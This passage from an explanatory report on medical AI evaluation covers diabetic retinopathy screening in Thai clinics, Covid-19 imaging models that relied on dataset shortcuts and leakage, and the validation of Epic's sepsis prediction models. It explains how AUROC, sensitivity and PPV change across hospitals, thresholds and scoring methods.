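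For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them. The developers had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality, to avoid unreliable results. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Under the original protocol, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work, and it frustrated nurses who saw no disease in the photograph. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing images. The system also had to upload each image for analysis, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

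None of this would lower a sensitivity or specificity calculated on gradable images, but it can greatly change the effect of screening. Among 1,000 patients, 80 of whom need referral, a system with the sensitivity and specificity from the 2016 US test would refer 139 if every photograph were usable. If it rejected the photographs of 200 patients at random and the clinic referred all 200, the total would be 311, with no change in the classifier's accuracy.

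During the study, the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This saved some patients a trip but returned part of the work to the specialists the system was meant to relieve.

The system's accuracy held up in a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, reported in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). The system gave results on the spot, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Measured against an expert panel's answers, the system's sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Specificity was about 95% for both.

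Beede's fieldwork ran alongside a study of the system's performance in the clinics, and the dates and shared authors suggest that this was the 2022 study. If so, the classifier was accurate during the same rollout that had problems with light, uploads and referrals, and the 2022 results don't come from a later, repaired version. The two studies measured different things. The 2022 study also excluded patients whose eyes couldn't be photographed and those with previously diagnosed severe disease, and its target was narrower than in 2016, so its sensitivity can't be compared directly with the earlier 97.5%.

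The study also did not show that fewer people went blind. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, noted that several expected benefits, such as more patients attending their referrals, were still unproven. Retina specialists, who are not the national program's usual graders, had provided the second reading. Extra referrals help only if the health system can treat the people referred.

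### Other retinopathy systems

Image classifiers were also accurate outside the laboratory in places other than Thailand. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI device to detect retinopathy without a clinician reading the image. Its main trial covered 900 people at ten primary care sites and found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* reports a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 91.1% for a rival system on more than 100,000 consecutive patient visits. In China, a national evaluation of about 47,000 patients found a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 92.5%, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*.

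These studies used different patients, cameras and definitions of disease, so they cannot show which system is best. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) made a direct comparison in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, running seven retinopathy systems on the same photographs from nearly 24,000 US veterans, regardless of image quality. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, so one product's success in a clinic is poor evidence for another product, even when both do the same job. The study used stored images, so it did not measure the effects of uploads or missed appointments.

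Some studies described as tests in real settings still exclude the hardest cases. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) describes a test in "real clinical settings" at a Spanish hospital. Nurses took 7,454 images during routine care, and the analysis excluded 259 (3.5%) as ungradable. This probably changed the result little, but in clinics where a fifth of images fail, the same rule would leave a large part of the problem out of the results.

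### How often performance fell, and by how much

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) give the most direct estimate for radiology in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. They compared the reported internal and external results of 86 algorithms on a scale from 0 to 1.

- 70 algorithms (81%) did at least slightly worse on external data.
- 42 (49%) lost 0.05 or more.
- 21 (24%) lost 0.10 or more.

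If algorithms performed equally well everywhere, chance would make the external score lower about half the time. The 81% is well above that, though many of the smallest drops may be noise. About half of the algorithms lost less than 0.05 or nothing, so severe drops were not typical. External scores can also be higher than internal ones. Zech and colleagues point out that this could happen when a model trained on noisy labels is tested on clear examples selected by a physician. Since most external validation uses stored data, these figures leave out the rejected images and slow connections that Beede's team saw.

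Most studies of medical imaging algorithms did not include external validation. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019, found it in 77 of 535. More recent reviews find it still uneven. In eye care, *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease*, published in 2026, found that 95 of 270 studies (35%) had any external validation on new patients, places or periods. *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy* found external validation in one study in 15 for this common skin cancer.

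Eight of the 13 studies in *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of AI for three-dimensional mammography, included external validation. Only one of the 13 reported both internal and external results, which readers need to work out how far performance fell. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed studies published from 2022 to mid-2025, still describes performance at new sites as a major concern holding back clinical use.

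*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* covers 35 studies. Eight excluded low-quality images, and the other 27 did not say how they handled image quality. A hospital reading those 27 studies cannot tell whether their scores would apply to its own images.

### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Zech's results give some support to training a network on more hospitals to improve its performance at new ones. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC in Indiana, 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the single-hospital networks, although with 39 pneumonia cases the difference is uncertain. That network also had the largest gap between internal and external scores, because pooling the hospitals had inflated the internal score. A large gap therefore doesn't always mean a worse model, and a buyer should look first at the external score.

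Pooling data works best when the hospital does not predict the diagnosis. Developers can ensure this by sampling the same share of ill patients from each site, as Zech's team did in the balanced version of its experiment, where the gap almost disappeared. But balancing discards data and corrects only for differences the developers know about. It would not stop a model from using chest drains to identify collapsed lungs, because the two are associated at every site.

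Image quality gates, like the one in Google's system, prevent a network from classifying blurred photographs. They also keep poor images from lowering the accuracy figures, but patients whose images are rejected have to come back or travel elsewhere. Better lighting and a specialist's review of rejected images can reduce these extra trips. Developers can also train the network on imperfect images so that fewer are rejected, but then they need to show that it classifies them correctly. A fair evaluation would report the share of patients who got no result alongside sensitivity and specificity.

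A hospital can also tune a system locally by moving the cut-off, recalibrating its risk estimates or retraining the network on the hospital's own cases. Moving the cut-off is easy and can correct for a different balance between missed cases and false alarms. Retraining can adapt a network to new scanners, but it needs labeled local cases, and there may be too few where the disease is rare. Indiana's 3,807 X-rays, which include 39 cases of pneumonia, would provide little data for retraining a network or even for validating the result locally.

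Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove shortcuts either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). Zech's team discovered the difference in machines only after inspecting the images by hand. Performance can also vary between sets of patients at one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a chest X-ray model on a second collection from the institution where it was trained, covering a partly later period. The AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.76.

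Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to identify, before patients are harmed, the subgroups where a model performs poorly. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set, but they may leave out one where the model fails. A clinician can look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the chest drain problem was found, but rare patterns are easy to miss. Software can group similar cases and compare their error rates. This worked fairly well for collapsed lung, where 17% of cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. It did not separate the subgroups usefully on the bone and joint X-rays.

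Later work has not removed these limits. Some training methods improve a network's performance on its worst subgroup, but they generally require labels showing which patients belong to it, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that hospital records often lack that information. Monitoring software can flag images that look unlike the training data. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), this software detects stark outliers but has difficulty detecting subtle changes in how a hospital takes its X-rays, which can lower accuracy without being flagged.

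## 2020 to 2023: Covid-19 models and contaminated datasets

In early 2020, hospitals were filling with Covid-19 patients, and many were short of laboratory tests. Researchers responded with hundreds of prediction models. Diagnostic models estimated whether a patient had the disease, often from a chest X-ray or CT scan. Prognostic models predicted whether an infected patient would die or need intensive care.

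Developers could build an imaging model quickly by downloading public X-rays and a standard network that already recognized everyday objects, then training the network further on the X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained several such networks, and each run took about five hours. Assembling well-documented images took far longer, so many developers used whatever was already online.

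### Two reviews of the models

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed the models as they appeared. They had found 31 by late March 2020, 66 by April 7 and 232 by July 1, including 75 that used medical images for diagnosis. They rated each model with PROBAST, a checklist for risk of bias in the choice of patients, the inputs, the outcome and the statistical analysis. All 232 had a high or unclear risk of bias.

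The final version, which covers studies up to February 2021, assesses only prognostic models, because tests for the infection had become widely available. Wynants and colleagues counted 381 new models and 225 external validations of existing ones. They rated 545 of these 606 (90%) at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk.

A high rating means that a model's reported performance is probably too good, though it does not prove that the model fails. The most common fault was too few patients. The median sample for developing a model was 414 patients, and the median number with the outcome was 74. A model developed on so few patients easily fits coincidences that will not recur. *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records* describes an extreme case, a CT score with an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting death in 27 patients. The reported confidence interval, 0.87 to 0.93, is much too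 narrow for so small a group.

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed only models that used chest images. They checked 2,212 papers for relevance and kept 319. They then dropped papers that didn't describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. Deep-learning papers had to meet eight items on a reporting checklist, and papers on older methods had to score at least 6 out of 36 on another. In total, 61 papers passed (62 in the published version).

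Of those 61 papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one area, and the risk for the other seven was unclear. Reported accuracy for the most popular X-ray networks ranged from 88% to 99%, yet the team judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use. The screening was strict and excluded some papers from leading journals, and a badly described model may still work. But even among the 61 papers that described their models well enough to pass, 47 reported only internal validation.

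Neither review measured performance in clinics, so the evidence that these models would have performed poorly there is indirect. But Wynants and colleagues identified eight prognostic models with adequate performance and a low risk of bias. One was the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model, which uses information available at admission, such as age, breathing rate and blood results. Four others were the QCovid models, which estimate the risk of hospital admission or death from Covid-19 in the general UK population. On external data, the QCovid models underestimated the danger to high-risk people until they were recalibrated.

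### How the image collections became contaminated

Roberts and colleagues found that anyone could add images to many of the public collections, so a developer could not be sure that a "Covid" X-ray came from a confirmed case. Other images came from journal articles, whose figures tend to show severe or unusual disease.

People then merged these collections and released them under new names, creating what Roberts's team called "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one did not realize that one of its component collections already contained another. A developer who downloaded such a dataset and split it at random could put copies of the same image in both the training and the test data. Using a second collection for external validation did not always prevent this overlap. One team tested its model on a supposedly separate collection that included both of the collections it had used for training.

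Duplicate images can raise a model's test score. Suppose a developer merges 600 X-rays with another 400, unaware that 200 of the 400 are copies from the first collection. Of the 1,000 merged files, 400 have a duplicate. The developer trains a network on 800 files chosen at random and tests it on the other 200. About 80 of the test files have a duplicate, and in about 64 cases the duplicate is in the training set. If the network has memorized its training images and classifies 70% of new images correctly, it will score about 80% on the test.

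| Test files | Number | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| With a copy in the training set | 64 | 64 |
| New to the network | 136 | 95 |
| Total | 200 | 159 (80%) |

The network's accuracy is 80% on the test but would be only 70% in a clinic, even if the patients there were just like those in the collection. Duplicates also distort comparisons between models. A network that memorizes nothing and classifies 75% of all images correctly would score 5 points lower than this one on the test, even though it would be 5 points more accurate in the clinic.

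Putting images of one patient in both the training and test sets can inflate a model's score. If a developer treats each slice of a CT scan as a separate case and divides the slices at random, nearly every test slice will have a neighbor in the training set. A network can then score close to 100% by recognizing each patient's anatomy, without learning anything about Covid-19. A patient-level split prevents this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. It works only if the files record which patient each image came from, and many public images had lost their original file data.

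### Patients with and without Covid-19 from different places

Many developers took their Covid images from one source and their comparison images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. This was a larger problem than duplicate images, and removing every duplicate would not have fixed it. In 16 of the 61 papers that Roberts's team examined, the comparison group came from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A network could do well on such data by telling adults from children. One early CT model had an AUROC of 0.996 in a test that, according to Wynants and colleagues, used Chinese patients with Covid-19 and American patients without it.

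Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from the X-rays. Networks still identified which collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and nearly 1, and predicted Covid-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

DeGrave and colleagues examined what networks learn from data like these, using two datasets. The first imitated those used for popular Covid models, with 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH Clinical Center. The second was meant to be fairer, since its positive and negative X-rays all came from the region of Valencia in Spain. The team kept each patient's images together when dividing the data, trained networks on one dataset and tested them on both. They reported the following AUROCs.

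| Training data | Internal test | External test (the other dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| Web images and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its advantage over chance (from 0.49 to 0.26) and the second lost about 60%. The Valencia result is more worrying because that dataset's developers had avoided the obvious mistake. But its negative X-rays came from a single hospital and an earlier collection, while its positive ones came from several hospitals, and those differences were apparently enough to cause the drop.

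The team tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on external data. Some Valencia patients might have tested positive but had normal lungs, which would make the external test harder, so the team counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19. The gap remained.

To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image, and arrows that journal authors had drawn. The researchers then used networks that redraw a negative X-ray to look positive, or the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

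Saliency maps can be hard to interpret, so the experiments that altered the X-rays are more convincing. When the researchers pasted the marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the network's estimated chance of Covid-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Pasting the negative X-ray's marker onto the positive one lowered its estimate only to about 99%, so the network was also using other evidence. In another negative X-ray, the researchers moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, and the estimate rose from about 1 in 76,000 to nearly 1%.

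These examples involve a few images, and the networks were reconstructions rather than the published models, though the team followed the published methods closely. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* reports that Pedrosa and colleagues also found that Covid networks scored well within a dataset and much worse across datasets.

Even the external scores may be too high. DeGrave's team showed that networks can recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both familiar and new hospitals. Technicians often X-ray very sick patients from the front because these patients cannot stand, so beam direction can predict Covid-19 in many hospitals. Like the chest drains in Oakden-Rayner's study, beam direction is a shortcut that external validation can miss.

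### Leakage in other medical models

The errors in Covid-19 research, which was unusually hurried, were also common in other fields. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found data leakage, affecting 294 papers in all, and distinguishes eight types of leakage.

| Type | What goes wrong | Medical example |
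|---|---|---|
| No test set | The score comes from the training data | A risk score tested on the patients used to build it |
| Joint pre-processing | Developers fill gaps or create extra cases before dividing the data | Artificial copies of rare cases end up on both sides |
| Joint feature selection | Developers choose inputs using the test cases too | Blood markers chosen from all patients |
| Duplicates | The same case is on both sides | Merged Covid X-ray collections |
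| Illegitimate features | An input gives away the answer | Blood-pressure drugs used to predict high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | Some test cases predate the training cases | A model trained on late 2020 and tested on early 2020 |
| Non-independence | Test and training cases are related | Tissue images from one patient on both sides |
| Sampling bias | The test cases do not represent the intended patients | Borderline cases left out of an autism test |

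Sampling bias overlaps with distribution shift, and earlier work did not count it as leakage. The other types of leakage are errors in how developers handle data, and most are avoidable.

Models built on patient records and laboratory results are especially affected when their data reveal a diagnosis that a doctor has already made. A prescription for blood-pressure drugs does this, as antibiotics do in a sepsis test. A model that relies on such data will not help with a patient whom nobody has diagnosed.

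Leakage through feature selection is harder to notice. Suppose a team measures 1,000 proteins in 50 patients, half of whom have cancer. Some proteins will match the diagnosis by chance. If the team picks the ten best matches using all 50 patients and only then sets aside ten patients for testing, it has chosen the proteins partly because they match the diagnosis in those ten patients. The model may then score well even if none of the proteins is related to cancer.

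By May 2024, the list in *Princeton University's Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which Kapoor and Narayanan maintain, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review in radiology found errors in 39 of 50 papers, and one in medicine found them in 21 of 24. Researchers often chose which literatures to review because they suspected a problem, so these figures do not give the error rate for medical AI as a whole. But most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they may have missed further errors. In 2023 researchers found leakage even in a cancer paper that *Nature* had published in 2020 and that others had cited more than 600 times, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

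### What has changed since

Researchers now have much clearer instructions. Roberts and colleagues asked developers to explain how they kept each patient's images on one side of the split, and to record the date or version of any public dataset, since its contents can change. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a 21-question form in which researchers argue, for each type of leakage, that their model is free of it. Princeton University's *REFORMS checklist template* has 32 questions on reporting studies that use machine learning. Software can also help by finding identical X-rays, for example, but it takes someone with medical knowledge to see that a prescription gives away the diagnosis. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, the documentation for a data-checking tool, follows Kapoor and Narayanan's categories but notes that several types are errors in method rather than properties of the data.

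Better-curated collections also seem to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that either sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative Covid X-rays in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive images for DeGrave's Valencia dataset. A collection can therefore pass this check and still produce shortcuts once a developer combines it with images from elsewhere.

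Reviews from 2025 suggest that the problem persists. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, which covers cancer biomarkers, calls leakage "a recurring problem" in machine-learning studies. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies* still cites AUROCs of up to 0.95 for Covid imaging, a figure that means little unless the reader knows how the studies split their data and where the comparison patients came from. Benchmark contamination is a version of the same problem in language models.

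It is harder to tell whether leakage has become rarer. Princeton's list includes a 2023 medical review in which 27 of 65 papers had no separate test set, and a 2024 review in which 3 of 15 had none. The second rate is lower, but 15 papers are too few to establish a trend, and the two reviews examined different sets of studies.

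## 2021 to 2026: sepsis alerts in hospital records

About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start, but early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat are common in other illnesses, as CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* notes. Software that checks every patient's record and warns staff early is therefore attractive, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had tested it.

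### The Epic Sepsis Model and its first independent test

Epic Systems sells patient-record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, trained on data from three health care organizations. The model combines items from the record, such as laboratory results, medications and age, in a weighted sum and converts the result to a score from 0 to 100. It calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and staff see an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Fierce Healthcare reported that by 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used the model. It came with Epic's record software, which probably helped it spread.

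In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's medical center, 2,552 (7%) of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83% and positive predictive value was 12%.

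The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, and 843 of them involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In most of the 843 cases, clinicians had already given antibiotics in time. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic replied that the analysis left out the tuning that should come before clinical use. It also said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but lowered sensitivity further, and the AUROC would still have been 0.63.

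Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. A model trained on such data learns to predict which patients doctors will treat for sepsis, and when.

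The model also did poorly elsewhere. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, only 550 (10%) had an alert in the six hours before sepsis began. The published sensitivity is higher, at 14.7%, because it excludes 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts came at other times. Among patients with both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis began. In a study of nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

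### Scores that rose after doctors had acted

Late alerts were predictable because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the patient's score and trigger an alert about someone already being treated. This is a form of data leakage, but unlike the leaked information in the Covid-19 datasets, the antibiotic order is available when the model runs in a hospital. By then, however, the prediction is of little use.

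In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on such late scores. They calculated the results three times for 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, each time discarding more of the later scores. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

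| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. An evaluation that includes every score up to that point therefore credits the model with detecting patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

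A blood culture order shows that clinicians suspect sepsis but doesn't treat the patient, so an alert that comes after it could still speed up antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues also tested this more lenient standard, counting all scores before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, and the AUROC was still only 0.55.

Leakage does not explain the whole drop, because predicting sepsis earlier is also harder. The team built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no clinicians' orders. When the team excluded scores after the first order, this model's AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. More than half of the drop for Epic's model may therefore reflect the harder task.

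The method may also have pushed the AUROC below 0.5, because the team used each patient's highest score and patients without sepsis often had many more hours to reach a high one. The safer conclusion is therefore that the model had almost no ability to find sepsis before clinicians did, not that it was worse than chance.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence that patients benefited. At least one randomized trial, described below, supports this claim.

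### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also fine-tune it on their own patients' records. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1.

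These adoption figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four US health systems. Each health system had fine-tuned version 2 and was using it for live alerts, while version 1 ran silently on the same patients. The team identified 7,401 encounters with sepsis using the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ dysfunction. They counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so the study leaves out untreated sepsis.

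To compare the sites, the team found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

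Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. The AUROCs Epic reported for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what the outside researchers found, unlike its figures for version 1.

The new model also seems to depend much less on clinicians' orders. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. When the model correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. This is good evidence that Epic fixed much of the timing problem. But the alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as proof of sepsis.

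The study's exclusions make the software's sensitivity look higher than it is. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour until blood count results are available, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a result. If they count as missed cases, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699) and to 54% at Emory. An alert could have given little warning for patients who were already so ill on arrival, but a hospital that expects the software to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would still overestimate its performance.

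The model worked best where sepsis tended to begin early in the hospital visit. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, which treats more complex patients. Sepsis that develops during a long hospital stay is harder to separate from the patient's other illnesses. Emory and MetroHealth also had many short visits by low-risk patients, which tends to raise the AUROC. The difference between 0.82 and 0.92 therefore doesn't mean that staff at Michigan tuned their model badly.

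### What happens when a hospital copies a threshold

The results from Michigan and Emory show why a hospital installing version 2 shouldn't copy another hospital's threshold. The table applies their published rates to 10,000 encounters at each site.

| | Michigan, threshold 14 | Emory, threshold 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 410 | 350 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 246 | 210 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 164 | 140 |
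| False alarms | about 1,630 | about 580 |

If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it could not flag more cases than it did at its own threshold of 14, and would almost certainly flag fewer, because every patient who reaches 37 has also passed 14. The study does not report how many fewer. If the number of flagged cases fell by half, the model would flag 123 and miss 287. Staff might well be pleased with the change, because they would get fewer false alarms and no alerts about the missed cases.

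If Emory instead adopts Michigan's 14, it will find more than 210 cases but have more than 580 false alarms. Staff who see too many false alarms may start dismissing alerts without checking the patient, a problem known as alert fatigue. Flagging the extra cases would then do patients little good.

The same score can mean different things at two hospitals because it is not a probability of sepsis, each hospital fine-tunes the model, and the patients differ. A hospital can find a suitable threshold by running the model on its own patients, if enough of them have sepsis.

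### Counting patients or counting scores

The figures so far count each hospital stay once. A stay with sepsis counts as a success if the patient's score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. Researchers call this encounter-level or patient-level scoring. In prediction-level scoring, they judge each score separately by whether sepsis follows within a set period, such as four hours.

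Suppose the model flags ten patients and two develop sepsis, for a patient-level PPV of 20%. Each patient's score stays above the threshold for ten hours, which gives 40 scores per patient and 400 in total. Only scores from the last four hours before sepsis count as correct, so the two patients with sepsis have 16 correct scores each. The prediction-level PPV is therefore 32/400, or 8%, although the model and patients are the same.

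The difference was larger in the four health systems. When only sepsis within the next four hours counted, PPV was 2% to 4%, and staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores for each one followed by sepsis. That number fell to 21 to 35 with a 12-hour period, and to 4 to 8 when sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, so staff would not see an alert for every high score. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

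*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston, where Version 2 was running silently without fine-tuning. The results below are for a threshold of 25.

| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
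| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

Patient-level scoring favored the model in two ways. For patients with sepsis, the team used only the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, so earlier false alarms in those patients did not count. For everyone else, the team used the highest score from the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

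The 0.62 is also well below the prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found with a four-hour period, but the two studies calculated them differently. Tuttle and colleagues averaged the AUROCs for each hour after admission, so they compared patients who had been in the hospital for the same length of time. Wong's team appears to have pooled scores from all hours. Because sepsis usually starts soon after arrival, a model can do well in a pooled comparison partly by giving new arrivals higher scores. The lack of fine-tuning near Boston may also have lowered Tuttle's result.

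Silencing alerts for eight hours further reduced the AUROC near Boston, to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence a later, correct alert. A hospital that tests the model without its silencing rule is therefore testing a different system from the one its staff will use.

The better measure depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, patient-level figures describe the work fairly well. If each alert interrupts a nurse who must decide whether the patient needs treatment now, prediction-level figures better reflect what the nurse will experience.

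### TREWS and COMPOSER

Two other systems have been associated with fewer deaths. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review. Its alerts prompt a clinician to confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays.

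This comparison is weak evidence that the alert itself saved lives, because TREWS had flagged all of these patients. Clinicians may confirm an alert more readily when the signs are clear or the ward is quiet, and those patients might do better anyway. The result does suggest that an alert helps little if nobody responds to it.

In April 2026 the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's device, which is based on TREWS. In a study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, it flagged 79.4% of those with sepsis and left 89.5% of the others unflagged, according to Innolitics' *K250680 · Bayesian Health, Inc.* (2026). Only 11.7% of individual flags were correct, which is between seven and eight false flags for each true one. The company describes it as the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. However, its inputs include medications and consultation orders, so the question Kamran's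 team asked about Epic's model applies here too. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records the decision as "substantially equivalent", meaning that the device is comparable to one already on the market, not that it improves survival.

COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that researchers at the University of California San Diego developed and installed in two emergency departments. To reduce false alarms, it labels a case "indeterminate" when the patient's data look unlike its training data. Alerts go to nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and in more than half of the responses, nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately.

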